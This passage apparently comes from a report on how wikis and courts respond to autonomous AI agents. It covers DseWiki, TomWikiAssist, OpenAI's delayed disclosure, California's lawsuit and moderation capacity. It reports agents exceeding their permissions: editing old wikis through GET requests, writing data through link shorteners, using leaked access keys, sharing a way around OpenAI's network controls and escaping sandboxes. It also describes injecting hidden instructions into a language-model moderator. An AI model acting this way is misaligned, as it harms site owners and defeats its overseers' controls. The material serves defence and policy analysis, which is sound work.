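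One compromise is to let only the operator appeal a block. Wikipedia's bot policy already comes close to this, since it treats a bot account as an alternative account of its operator. Under the compromise, editors could read an agent's messages but wouldn't have to answer them. To get the block reviewed, the operator would post a request from their own account, which could be pseudonymous, and accept responsibility for what the agent had done.

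This would have worked well for TomWikiAssist. Jacobs accepts responsibility for the agent, and he could have explained his instructions and promised to change them, or asked for approval for a different task. It was also his place to object to attempts to identify him. Editors would have had one conversation with the person in charge instead of a long one with a program. They could still have asked the agent questions. Lebleu's questions produced useful information about how it worked, but editors need to check an agent's description of its own instructions with the operator.

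At matplotlib, the compromise would have achieved less. The operator had left the agent to handle comments and didn't appear until several days after the attack. The maintainers could have waited for the operator without answering the agent's reply, and the project would have lost nothing, since they wouldn't have merged the code anyway. But refusing to argue with an agent doesn't stop it from publishing an attack elsewhere. Closing every official route might encourage this, but neither case proves that it does, because Crabby-rathbun could still comment on GitHub when it published its attack, and Jacobs may have prompted TomWikiAssist's posts.

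The hardest case for the compromise is a person an administrator has mistaken for an agent. That person has no agent or operator and needs to be able to appeal. If administrators could dismiss requests that seemed to come from a program, people mistaken for agents would be the least likely to get a review, even though they need it most. Asking appellants to prove that they are human wouldn't solve this, because writing style is poor evidence and few volunteers would want to collect identity documents.

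A better question is who will take responsibility for the account. A wrongly accused person can reply "I will", and so can an operator. An agent can give the same answer falsely, so some agents will get a review they shouldn't have. But the reviewer can ask for a specific commitment, such as no new articles for three months, and block the account again if it breaks that commitment. Giving an agent one undeserved review, and perhaps a short period of editing under close watch, does less harm than shutting out innocent newcomers.

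Operators might also have their agents write the appeals. Wikipedia's rule against using generative AI in discussions covers this but is hard to enforce. Reviewers can make the practice less rewarding by asking two or three short questions about the account, such as what instructions the agent had and who could change them. Answering takes only a few minutes for an operator who knows the answers, and an operator who can't answer doesn't have enough control over the agent to promise anything on its behalf.

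If a blocked agent is right about a mistake but has no operator willing to speak up, another editor can raise the matter in their own name. Wikipedia's blocking policy forbids people to edit at the direction of a blocked user unless they can show that the changes are productive and that they have their own reasons for making them. An editor who checks the agent's claim and finds it correct has such a reason. TomWikiAssist's request for an uninvolved editor to take its complaint to the noticeboard was therefore sensible, as long as that editor was free to ignore it.

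For this to work, the agent needs somewhere to post the claim, so administrators should leave its talk page open after a block, as they normally do for people, and close it only if the agent floods the page or exposes someone's private information there. If no operator appears and no editor finds merit in the agent's claims, the block stays in place. The block protects only the site that imposed it, so moderators who want the agent stopped everywhere have to reach someone who can switch it off.

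## Going to the operator, the AI company or the courts

Blocks and page locks protect one site from accounts that its moderators can find. Moderators need outside help when they can't identify the operator, when agents keep coming back under new names, or when the same agents are using many sites. DseWiki had all three problems by mid-June 2026. Whether moderators should go to the operator, the AI company or the courts depends on what each can stop and what the moderators can prove.

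| Whom to contact | What they can stop | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Every copy of the agent | Links to the edits, their times and the rule they broke |
| AI company | Its own agents, or a customer's use of its model | Exact text and times, and some sign that its model was involved |
| Cloud host | The servers a customer rents | Network addresses and exact times, with the time zone |
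| Regulator | A company's unlawful practice, after an investigation | A named company and a law that the regulator enforces |
| Court | Whatever its order forbids | A defendant, a legal claim and usually proof of harm |

It makes sense to try the operator first, since an operator can act within minutes and doesn't need legal proof.

If the operator is a customer of an AI company, the company can cut off their access. But it can be hard to tell which company to contact, because a wiki's logs don't show which model wrote an edit, and some operators use more than one company's models, as crabby-rathbun's did. A moderator should send the exact wording and times of a few unusual posts, because the company may be able to search its own records for them. If the operator runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no AI company can switch it off.

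A cloud host can look up which customer was using an address at a given moment, but it will rarely tell a stranger who that customer is without a court order. Suspending the customer may not stop the agents. According to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the DseWiki researchers' own report, the agents also used addresses from two other cloud companies and from Tor, a network that hides where a visitor connects from.

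Regulators and courts are too slow to stop edits in progress. But they can force a company to change how it runs its agents, which could protect sites whose communities have never heard of the case.

### The search for other affected sites

A wiki's owner sees only what the agents do on that wiki. Within hours of the first reports about DseWiki on 4 September, volunteers were looking for the same agents elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German researcher, gave his own AI agent the published data and told it to search for the odd names and phrases the DseWiki agents had used.

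Other investigators matched strings of data and also looked for similar usernames or work on the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. They traced some of the activity to Microsoft Azure addresses. In a second Reuters story, on 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman compared the findings of six investigators or groups. Nolan (2026) gave a lower total the same day in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

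| Who counted | Sites besides DseWiki | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Von Arx's group, the Nightingale Collective | 23 | Satter and Seetharaman |
| Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit | 18 | Satter and Seetharaman |
| Swarmchasers, a volunteer group | At least 14 | Axios |
| Nightingale and other researchers | At least 12 | Nolan |
| Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer | At least 10 | Satter and Seetharaman |

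These totals overlap, so adding them would count many sites twice. They also seem to use different standards, since both the 12 and the 23 appear to come from Nightingale's work. The totals also depend on what counts as a site. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki, and someone could count those as six sites or as one host.

Most of the finds were small. On a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008, agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. On a Polish text-sharing site, they left almost 120 messages about the Iowa statistics, most on 16 June, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Activity on DseWiki jumped the same day, which strengthens the link. Agents had also linked to the same two US budget documents on the Polish site and a video-game wiki, and DeGraff used the documents' file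 and folder numbers to connect the two sites.

Many of the sites were old, which probably made them useful to the agents. The agents were supposed to read the web without posting to it. A browser normally sends one kind of request to fetch a page (GET) and another to submit a form (POST), but some older wikis also accept an edit through a GET request that carries the new text in the web address. An agent can therefore edit these wikis even if its POST requests are blocked. Wiki owners can prevent this by making their software refuse edits sent through GET requests.

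The agents also wrote data through link shorteners, which turn a long web address into a short one. The shorteners at the University of Toronto and Vanderbilt University published statistics on who had followed each link, and data that agents added to the links they visited appeared in those statistics. Nolan reports that agents requested one address at Vanderbilt tens of thousands of times.

Agents had found other people's exposed access keys, which work like passwords for software, and used them to query an FBI database of public crime statistics. At least one key then appeared in Vanderbilt's public log. DeGraff reported the key to the FBI and the university without testing it. A site owner who finds agents' notes should check them for credentials before publishing them as evidence.

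The agents very likely used more than ten sites besides DseWiki, because everyone Reuters interviewed reached that conclusion, using several methods. The figure of 23 is less certain because Reuters couldn't verify each claim, and Axios reported that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company.

Agents from different companies can also behave alike. The law firm Steptoe describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents, mostly running Anthropic's Mythos 5, turned a public GitHub repository into a shared message board. A page full of agents' notes is therefore not enough evidence that the agents came from OpenAI.

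### OpenAI's disclosure and its contact with site owners

OpenAI has not said when it learned about DseWiki. The network records suggest that somebody there knew by late June. According to collusion.wiki, the first visits from addresses linked to OpenAI came on 21 June, the agents stopped the next day, and 33 such addresses visited the wiki on 26 June. The records don't show how widely this was known inside the company.

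According to Nolan's earlier article, unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. After a more serious incident in July, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said OpenAI had refused to answer.

The July incident was a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's final report on the break-in, published on 26 August, didn't explicitly mention the wiki. A spokesperson told Reuters that the two events were unrelated and that the wiki didn't belong in that report. That reasonably explains the omission, but not why OpenAI hadn't told the wiki's owner.

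OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 5 September, the day after Reuters published its first story. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints the statement, in which OpenAI confirms that its agents "wrote to several internet sites" but doesn't name the sites. OpenAI had treated the activity as misalignment, meaning that its models had behaved in ways it didn't intend, and considered it similar to cases it had already published. It had treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident, which it said it disclosed the day after contacting Hugging Face. OpenAI also said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

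The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts the distinction between the two incidents but notes that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers incident reporting. The distinction also makes more sense for an AI company than for a site owner, because a research finding can wait for a scheduled publication but the owner of a wiki needs to know at once who is filling it with pages.

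Leitner told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. A few hours after Reuters showed its findings to OpenAI, the company sent him an unsigned email about the incident. This was 80 days after the first visits from OpenAI's addresses, and he said the email fell "considerably short" of what he had expected. OpenAI also contacted the University of Toronto shortly after the story appeared. The timing suggests that press attention prompted the messages, although OpenAI may already have been preparing them.

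OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in October that the company had notified affected organisations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. His statement concerned the Hugging Face incident and the wider review of agents' activity that followed, so it doesn't show that every wiki owner got a message. No owner appears to have announced compensation. Januschewsky (2026) stresses in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that in October the public again heard about agents' activity from the affected site, this time the Wikimedia Foundation.

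On 16 September, OpenAI published its promised reporting rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on earlier cases. Any employee can flag an incident, and safety staff then decide whether to make it public. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which may involve notifying third parties, have no fixed deadline.

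Under the 12-day target, counting from 22 June, OpenAI would have made the DseWiki activity public by about 9 July, roughly eight weeks before the researchers did. But The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the track without a deadline is meant particularly for cases involving third parties, so an incident on an outside wiki might well go there. A separate deadline for telling the wiki's owner would fix this. OpenAI could send the owner a short notice with the account names and dates within a day or two, and publish its analysis when it was ready.

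### Agents that sites can identify and refuse

Site owners would need less help from AI companies if they could identify and block agents themselves. Petrillo and Müller of the Wikimedia Foundation explain in their presentation *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that this is hard at present because anyone can claim to be "AIbot", and limits meant for one badly behaved program can affect everyone who reuses Wikipedia's content. They also found that large companies don't always know what traffic they send, since several teams may be collecting the same data.

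The simplest remedy is a public list of network addresses, which OpenAI and several other companies publish for their web crawlers. When a request arrives with the client name of one of these crawlers, the site can check whether its address is on that company's list. Even an old wiki can do this in its server settings. This exposes impostors who use the crawler's name from another address, but it doesn't cover agents that customers run on rented servers.

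A newer proposal, Web Bot Auth, relies on digital signatures. Engineers are developing it at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It works as follows:

1. The operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a set location on its own website.
2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, and the request includes a pointer to the public key.
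3. The site fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches, has not expired and was made for that site.

An impostor can copy an agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. A site that checks the signature can therefore apply a rule to that agent's operator, for example by letting the operator's agents read pages but rejecting their edits. The signature is tied to a key rather than an IP address, so it still works when the agent moves to another cloud host.

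A valid signature shows who controls the key but not whether the agent will behave. A spammer can register a web domain and sign every request correctly. The site could at least refuse everything signed with that key, but the spammer could get around the block by registering another domain.

Neither method detects an agent that leaves out its signature and client name. Its requests look like those of a person using an ordinary browser, because people don't sign their requests either. A site that refused all unsigned requests would turn away almost all of its human visitors.

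One compromise is to refuse unsigned edits only when they come from data centres. On DseWiki this would have stopped nearly all the suspected edits, because they came from Azure. It would not stop an agent like HermeneuticMind, whose edits appeared to come from homes.

AI companies could make signatures harder for agents to omit by adding them at a gateway that all their agents' traffic has to pass through. This should work for an agent that breaks a wiki's rules while staying on its company's network, but it is less reliable for one that gets around the gateway. On 20 June, an agent on DseWiki posted a way to get around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another agent claimed to have used it.

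### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that, during a security evaluation, its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. The dispute is over whether OpenAI broke the law by letting this happen.

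Bonta claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other people's systems without permission. He also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, he argues that the danger unsafe testing poses to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its benefits to society.

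The second claim depends heavily on risk, because the known damage from the break-in was limited. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests. OpenAI could use this to argue that the break-in did not harm a considerable number of people. The state can answer that the same failure kept happening. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public. That count includes losses of control whether or not they led to a successful attack. The complaint also lists the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites among the affected parties.

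The complaint also describes an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, in which an agent allegedly escaped its sandbox and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. An agent that edits once a second could make 7,200 edits in that time, so a court order requiring such runs to be stopped automatically would matter to wikis.

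Bonta wants the court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 per proven violation on each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the maximum penalties would total $400,000. If the court counted each of the roughly 17,600 agent actions that Hugging Face recovered, they would total about $88 million. It's unclear from reports of the complaint which method the state prefers.

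In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. If other labs have the same problem, that is a reason for rules that cover them all, but it doesn't refute the claim that OpenAI's own safeguards were inadequate. No court has ruled on either of Bonta's claims.

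### The legal position of a volunteer wiki

A win for California might protect wikis in future but would probably pay them nothing. Civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law go to public funds. The state can also seek the return of money that OpenAI gained unfairly, but a wiki whose volunteers lost time deleting pages gave OpenAI no money to return.

A wiki's owner could sue separately under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows private claims over unauthorised access to computers. The owner must usually show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The person who runs DseWiki spent hours cleaning up. If a court valued that work at $40 an hour, the owner would need 125 hours to reach the threshold, and the court might not count unpaid work as a loss at all.

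The owner would also have to show that the access was unauthorised, which is difficult on a site that invites everyone to edit. A clear refusal helps. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had broken the Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. Facebook required users to log in, so the ruling may not apply to an open wiki, but sending a written refusal to a known operator takes little effort.

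California also lets people sue over interference with their property, including computers. The state's Supreme Court limited such claims in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which a former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff. Intel lost because the emails hadn't damaged or disrupted its computers, and the time staff spent on them didn't count as harm to the computers. A wiki that agents knock offline would therefore have a stronger claim than one they fill with unwanted pages.

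The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The deadlines Nolan gives, 15 days in general and two days for the most severe cases, come from the code of practice that OpenAI signed. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when it had arrived. LB.ua's *Агенти OpenAI захопили німецький вікіфорум і тижнями приховували цей інцидент* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission has begun an investigation, but Nolan's article doesn't confirm this.

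It is unclear whether the Act required a report. Its definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law. Several thousand unwanted pages on a dormant wiki don't obviously qualify. The Act also largely exempts research and testing on models before their release, so the incident may have been exempt if the agents ran on an unreleased model. Filing a report doesn't settle either question, because a company may report an incident as a precaution.

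Reports made under the reporting duty go to the Commission, and the duty doesn't entitle a site owner to be notified or compensated. The EU's new product liability rules cover software and some destroyed or corrupted data, but only for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. For the events of that summer, a European owner would have to rely mainly on national law about damage and fault. No court appears to have decided such a claim by a volunteer wiki against the operator of an autonomous agent.

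The best evidence of fault may be records of the agents' instructions and reasoning, which OpenAI may hold. US courts can order parties to a lawsuit to hand over relevant data, and Steptoe thinks that agents' messages to one another could have legal consequences for this reason. But a wiki's owner has to sue to get the records, which costs far more than most wikis could hope to recover.

Volunteer wikis might do better by acting together, or by sending their evidence to a regulator that is already investigating. They should save the logs and edit history before the clean-up, record the hours spent on repairs, and keep any message telling the operator to stop. Leitner declined to tell Reuters whether he had contacted the authorities, but he said he thought the people and organisations behind the agents were responsible, not "a supposedly moral machine".

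## Whether human deliberation can keep pace with automated editing

Moderators can often stop an agent without waiting for editors to agree on a rule. This matters because an agent can save an edit every second, while discussions among Wikipedia editors take weeks. Moderators have to notice bad edits, stop them, and agree on a rule for similar cases, but only the last of these needs a long discussion.

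### Edits before a stop, and the backlog afterwards

Suppose an agent makes *r* edits an hour, moderators take *n* hours to notice it, and they need another *s* hours to stop it. The number of edits it makes in that time is:

*E* = *r* × (*n* + *s*)

An agent that makes 60 edits an hour will make 65 if moderators notice it after an hour and block it five minutes later. If they must hold a week's discussion before anyone may block it, the agent will make 10,140 edits. Slow rule-making therefore does a lot of harm when nobody can act without a rule. It does much less harm on English Wikipedia, where administrators can already block an unapproved bot on sight.

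Cleanup is also limited by moderators' time. If bad edits arrive at a rate of *a* per day, each takes *c* hours to repair, and moderators have *h* hours a day in total, the backlog grows whenever *a* × *c* is greater than *h*. Both formulas assume a steady rate and treat every bad edit as equally harmful, but they are still useful for finding out whether a community's problem is noticing, stopping or repairing bad edits.

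### A faulty bot in 2008

On 11 August 2008, a Wikipedia editor called Kaldari checked a watchlist, which shows recent changes to pages an editor follows, and found a malfunctioning bot. Kaldari wrote on the site's bot policy talk page that the bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours (*Bot policy/Archive 23*, 2008). That is about eight edits a minute, close to the customary limit of ten at the time. Nearly all the damage came from the delay in noticing the bot, since taking another five minutes to stop it would have added only about 40 edits.

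Kaldari suggested limiting new bots to five edits a minute for their first 1,000 edits. That limit would still have allowed 600 edits over the same two hours. Another editor, Carl, replied that a trial usually consists of 50 or 100 edits. At this bot's pace, a 50-edit trial would have ended after six minutes. A cap on total edits is the better safeguard because it doesn't depend on how quickly people notice a problem.

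Carl also thought the main reason to limit a bot's speed after its trial was to protect the servers, since editors can undo faulty edits quickly with rollback tools. Another participant, Franamax, wanted every bot to be able to reverse its own edits, but suspected this was a long way off. Such safeguards help with operators who apply for approval. An operator who doesn't apply never goes through the trial, so moderators have to rely on whatever limits the software puts on all new accounts.

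### The backlog on DseWiki

The moderator of DseWiki noticed the agents' pages before most of the edits arrived, so stopping the edits and repairing the wiki was harder than noticing the problem. Willison estimates that the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, or about 1,860 a day. If a moderator needed 20 seconds to check and undo each one, a day's edits would take a little over ten hours.

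Each day, a volunteer with two hours to spare would undo 360 edits and fall behind by about 1,500. After a week, about 10,500 edits would be waiting. Clearing them would take another 29 days, even if the agents made no more edits.

These figures depend heavily on how the moderator works. In the researchers' published dataset, the agents made about three edits to each page. If deleting a page takes the same 20 seconds, removing whole pages would reduce the daily work to a little over three hours. A script that deletes every page created since a certain date might take only minutes. If the moderator locks page creation first, *a* falls to zero for new pages. A moderator who can change the site's settings therefore doesn't need to match the agents' editing speed, which nobody can do by hand.

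### TomWikiAssist and agents that work slowly

TomWikiAssist would have been easy for volunteers to keep up with. They flagged it within a week of its first edits, and one block stopped its work on articles.

The agent's editing speed didn't reveal that it was automated, so someone had to read its work closely to discover it. The Wikipedian notes that volunteers review every newly created article, and this is how they caught the agent. Not all small changes to existing articles get that kind of attention, and IBTimes UK reports that editors had accepted some of the agent's changes before anyone raised concerns.

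If each of an agent's edits has a 2% chance of exposing it, the agent will make 50 edits on average before somebody recognises it, which takes ten days at five edits a day. If it writes well enough to lower the chance to one in 1,000, the average rises to 1,000 edits, about as many as the faulty bot made in two hours in 2008. At five a day, these would take 200 days. By then, other editors would have rewritten many of the same passages, and rollback would no longer work on those pages.

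Faster blocking would barely help in this example, because editors take months to notice the agent and only minutes to stop it. Closer checks of sources would help more. In the Wikipedia discussion that The Wikipedian describes, one editor bet that any participant could create an agent that edited undetected. That may be right, but nobody can count the agents that editors have missed.

### How ClueBot NG reverts vandalism

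Wikipedia's editors were using software to help them notice bad edits long before AI agents arrived. ClueBot NG, which two volunteers created in 2010, detects and reverts vandalism by itself.

The developers start with a large set of past edits that people have classified as vandalism or not. They use part of this set to train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, so that it can score new edits. They use another part to measure how often the scores are wrong. If an edit scores above a chosen threshold, the bot reverts it and warns the user. People get involved only if somebody objects or the bot misses vandalism.

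A low threshold catches more vandalism but reverts more good edits, so the developers first decide what rate of false positives, or wrongly reverted edits, to allow. According to a copy of Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* saved in 2024, the bot catches about 55% of vandalism if they allow a false-positive rate of 0.25%, and about 40% if they allow 0.1%. They first used the higher rate and later switched to the lower one.

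Suppose people make 10,000 edits and 500 of them are vandalism.

| False-positive setting | Vandalism reverted | Good edits reverted | Vandalism left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 275 | About 24 | 225 |
| 0.1% | 200 | About 10 | 300 |

The stricter setting spares about 14 good contributors in this example, but volunteers have to find 75 more bad edits themselves.

The bot classifies more than 90% of edits correctly at the threshold that gives the best overall accuracy. But overall accuracy is the wrong target for a bot that acts alone. If 5% of edits are vandalism, a program that never reverted anything would be right 95% of the time. A program that mistook 5% of good edits for vandalism would revert 475 of the 9,500 good edits in the example above.

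In November 2010, a Wikipedia editor complained that ClueBot NG was reverting good-faith edits. Crispy1989, an operator of the bot, replied in *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) that false positives were essentially inevitable and that people generally accepted a rate of 0.25% in exchange for removing more than half of all vandalism. Crispy1989 added that most of the good edits the bot reverted were poor in some way, and that the stranger mistakes should almost disappear as the dataset grew.

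In this case, people discussed how many mistakes they would tolerate. The bot could still work quickly because it applied their answer to each new edit without another discussion.

### What happened when the bot stopped

ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, each time for several days to several weeks. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these outages as natural experiments. While the bot was down, the overall time to revert an edit almost doubled. At first, other editors and tools also reverted a smaller share of the edits made during the outages. They eventually dealt with those edits, but far more slowly than the bot would have.

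The outages weren't randomly timed, so something else could have slowed the reverts, though a coincidence is less likely across four separate outages. The study is good evidence that the bot kept readers from seeing a lot of vandalism and that Wikipedia could manage without it for a while.

The community could manage without the bot only because the remaining volunteers and tools had enough capacity to catch up. Suppose 120 bad edits arrive each hour and people can revert 100. If the bot catches 40%, people have 72 left to revert and can keep up. Without the bot, the backlog grows by 20 an hour, or 480 a day, until fewer bad edits arrive. The delay before a bad edit is reverted would then keep growing instead of settling at double its old length. The vandalism of 2011 evidently stayed within the volunteers' capacity over time, but a large group of agents could exceed it.

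ClueBot NG's catch rate may not apply to agents' edits either. The bot was trained on vandalism, and a fluent paragraph with an invented source has little in common with a page full of insults. Its developers would need many labelled examples of agents' edits to measure how well it recognises them. Editors would also have to agree on the labels, which is harder when the text is plausible.

### How automatic rejection affects newcomers

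Rejecting edits quickly can reduce the number of volunteers. Halfaker et al. identified Wikipedia's strict quality control and its algorithmic tools for rejecting contributions as key causes of the fall in newcomer retention. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (Zhou, Cho and Terveen, 2025) cites later research that also found that anti-vandalism bots drive away newcomers by reverting good-faith edits that look suspicious.

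In the backlog formula, having fewer newcomers eventually means a smaller *h*. If a community lost 5% of its volunteer hours each year, it would have about 40% fewer after ten years. A bot that saves volunteers time every day could therefore still reduce the community's total hours in the long run if it also reduces the number of newcomers.

Zhou and her co-authors also describe a milder method, in which a bot queues suspected vandalism and an editor decides whether to revert it and send a warning. This takes more human time than an automatic revert, but editors don't have to search through every recent change. A community could combine the two by having a bot revert only the edits it scores as most likely to be vandalism and queue the doubtful ones. If agents filled the queue faster than people could read it, editors could temporarily lower the score needed for an automatic revert and check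 a sample of the reverts afterwards.

### Language models as moderators

A language model could check things that ClueBot NG can't, such as whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. This might help editors notice slow agents, because the model could examine every small change instead of only new articles.

The simplest method is to give a model the community's written policy and ask whether an edit complies. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) call this "policy-as-prompt" in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and a post, then returns a label and an explanation. Moderators can change what such a system enforces by rewriting a sentence of the policy, whereas ClueBot NG's developers have to train their network on new examples.

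Neumann and colleagues argue that these instructions cannot guarantee any particular behaviour. The AI company's instructions take priority over the moderator's, so a model might flag a quoted slur in an article about hate speech even if the wiki's policy allows it. Contributors can also try to manipulate the model through the text it is checking. For example, an agent could add a hidden comment claiming that administrators had already approved its edit.

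Another objection would apply even to a model that followed its instructions perfectly. Besides applying written rules, moderators discuss difficult cases, hear appeals and adjust the rules as the community's views change. If a model takes over the routine cases, volunteers may lose the experience they need to do this work well. They may also start writing rules that are easy for the model to interpret instead of rules that suit the community. Some moderators may keep the prompt secret so that nobody can exploit it, but then members can't see which rules the model is applying.

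Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human decisions or supplement discussion, because a model can't take responsibility for what it does. Their argument is short and draws on earlier research rather than a test of AI moderation, so it doesn't show how often a current model makes mistakes. They expect the technical weaknesses to matter less as models improve.

The argument about governance is convincing for permanent bans and for the rules themselves, but weaker for a temporary hold on a suspicious edit. ClueBot NG can't take responsibility either, but its operators can, and editors approved the bot after a public trial. Editors could likewise require a language model to have a published prompt, tests on past edits, a named operator who is responsible for it, and a way for anyone to challenge its decisions.

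The test would have to be fairly large. Even if a model wrongly flagged none of 300 good edits, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 1%, using a 95% confidence limit. Showing that the rate was no higher than ClueBot NG's 0.1% would take about 3,000 good edits with no mistakes. The operator would need to repeat the test after changing the prompt or the model, since either could change the results. The test set should also include edits that contain instructions aimed at the model.

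### Wikipedia's deliberation since February 2026

In mid-February 2026, editors began a discussion titled "AI agents are coming - what's the current state of protection?" on the village pump, Wikipedia's general discussion board. By the time The Wikipedian described it the following month, more than 36 people had written over 140 comments. Some editors were calm, but one called the new AI capabilities an existential threat to the project, and another thought AI was already destroying it.

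| Date in 2026 | What happened | What it improved |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | Editors begin the village pump discussion | Agreement on a rule |
| 6 March | Volunteers flag TomWikiAssist, and an administrator then blocks it | Noticing and stopping |
| 19 March | Editors report a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which an administrator then blocks | Noticing and stopping |
| 20 March | Editors vote 40 to 2 for the guideline against AI-written articles | Agreement on a rule |
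| 16 September | An edit filter starts flagging citations that may have come from AI | Noticing |
| 24 September | A warning for people who paste in chatbot text becomes standard on English Wikipedia | Noticing |
| 8 October | The same warning becomes standard on the other Wikipedias | Noticing |

The vote took place about five weeks after the village pump discussion began, but editors had been trying to write a general policy on language models since 2023. According to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026), Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, said earlier attempts had failed because editors agreed that something had to change but disagreed about how. Some found the drafts too vague, others too rigid.

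By March, the workload had helped change people's minds. Lebleu said in Futurism's *Wikipedia Editors Tried and Tried to Work With AI Content* that more and more reports to administrators involved language models and that editors "were being overwhelmed". The long delay therefore came partly from disagreement about whether AI was useful. A faster voting procedure wouldn't have settled that disagreement in 2023, and might have produced a rule that editors soon had to replace.

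Procedure can delay a rule change even after most people agree to it. In the 2022 discussion of mass article creation, a proposed change technically had enough votes, but the editors who closed the discussion for Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee later clarified that the consensus wasn't strong enough to change the bot policy. Opponents had pointed out that the proposal didn't define how many articles counted as mass creation, and that the bot policy doesn't govern human editing. Halfaker et al. found that Wikipedia's formal rule-making had become resistant to change, especially to proposals from newer editors.

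Editors can agree much faster when they only want to stop something, because they don't have to agree on what should replace it. In June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation began testing AI-written summaries at the top of articles and halted the plan the same month after editors objected strongly.

No separate rule for autonomous agents appears to have followed the village pump discussion. The changes in September and October were to software. The warning about pasted text is for people using Wikipedia's visual editor, so an agent that edits through a programming interface won't receive it.

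### Acting first and discussing afterwards

One discussion can settle any number of edits, so editors can keep up with an agent as long as they don't have to discuss each edit separately. Suppose the 42 people who voted on the March guideline each spent half an hour on it, or 21 hours in total. If editors then used the guideline to remove 10,000 generated passages, the discussion would have taken less than eight seconds per passage, and even less if they removed more.

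Wikipedia editors usually stop damage first, in a way that others can undo, and discuss it afterwards. For example, an editor reverts a change and then explains why on the talk page, or an administrator blocks an unapproved bot and then hears from its operator. An administrator could block TomWikiAssist without waiting for the March vote because editors had agreed years earlier that bots need approval.

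In August 2025, Wikipedia editors gave administrators the power to delete the most obvious AI-generated articles immediately, without the usual discussion, which lasts about a week. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* reported one argument for the change, that editors have to be able to delete bogus content as quickly as other people can generate it.

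The average number of articles awaiting deletion equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days each one stays. If people and agents create 100 bogus articles a day and each stays up for a week, about 700 are online at any time. If administrators delete each one within two hours, there are about eight. Administrators can restore good articles they delete by mistake.

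Some harm can't be fully undone, because even after an administrator hides a private address or a false accusation, people may remember it or have already copied it to another site. Acting before deliberating is even more important in such cases, though it only limits the harm.

Agents could also disrupt the discussion itself. If each of the 36 participants in the village pump discussion spent a minute on each of its 140 comments, they would need 2 hours and 20 minutes each, or 84 hours in total. An agent that added 1,000 comments would give each participant almost 17 more hours of reading. Wikipedia already prohibits using generative AI in discussions, and a community could also limit an important vote to established accounts. That limit would exclude some newcomers, so it makes more sense when agents are flooding a discussion than as a general rule.

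### Wrongful blocks and tired volunteers

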